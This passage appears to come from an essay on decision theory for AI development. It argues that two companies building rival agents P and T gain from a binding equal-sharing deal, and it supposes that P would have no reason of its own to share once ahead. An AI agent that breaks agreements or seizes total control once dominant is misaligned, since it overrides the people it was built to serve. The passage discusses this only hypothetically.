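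The veil can also be partly real. Suppose two companies are building P and T and neither knows whose agent will be stronger. If each company's owners value getting nothing at 0, half of the universe at 0.95 and all of it at 1, an even chance of winning everything is worth 0.5 to them, and a binding agreement to share equally is worth 0.95. They would prefer the agreement even without imagining being each other or caring about fairness. However, they need to build agents that will honour it, since P will have no reason of its own to share once it is ahead. They also need to sign before either company's chance of winning passes 95%, because the agreement would then no longer be in that company's interest.
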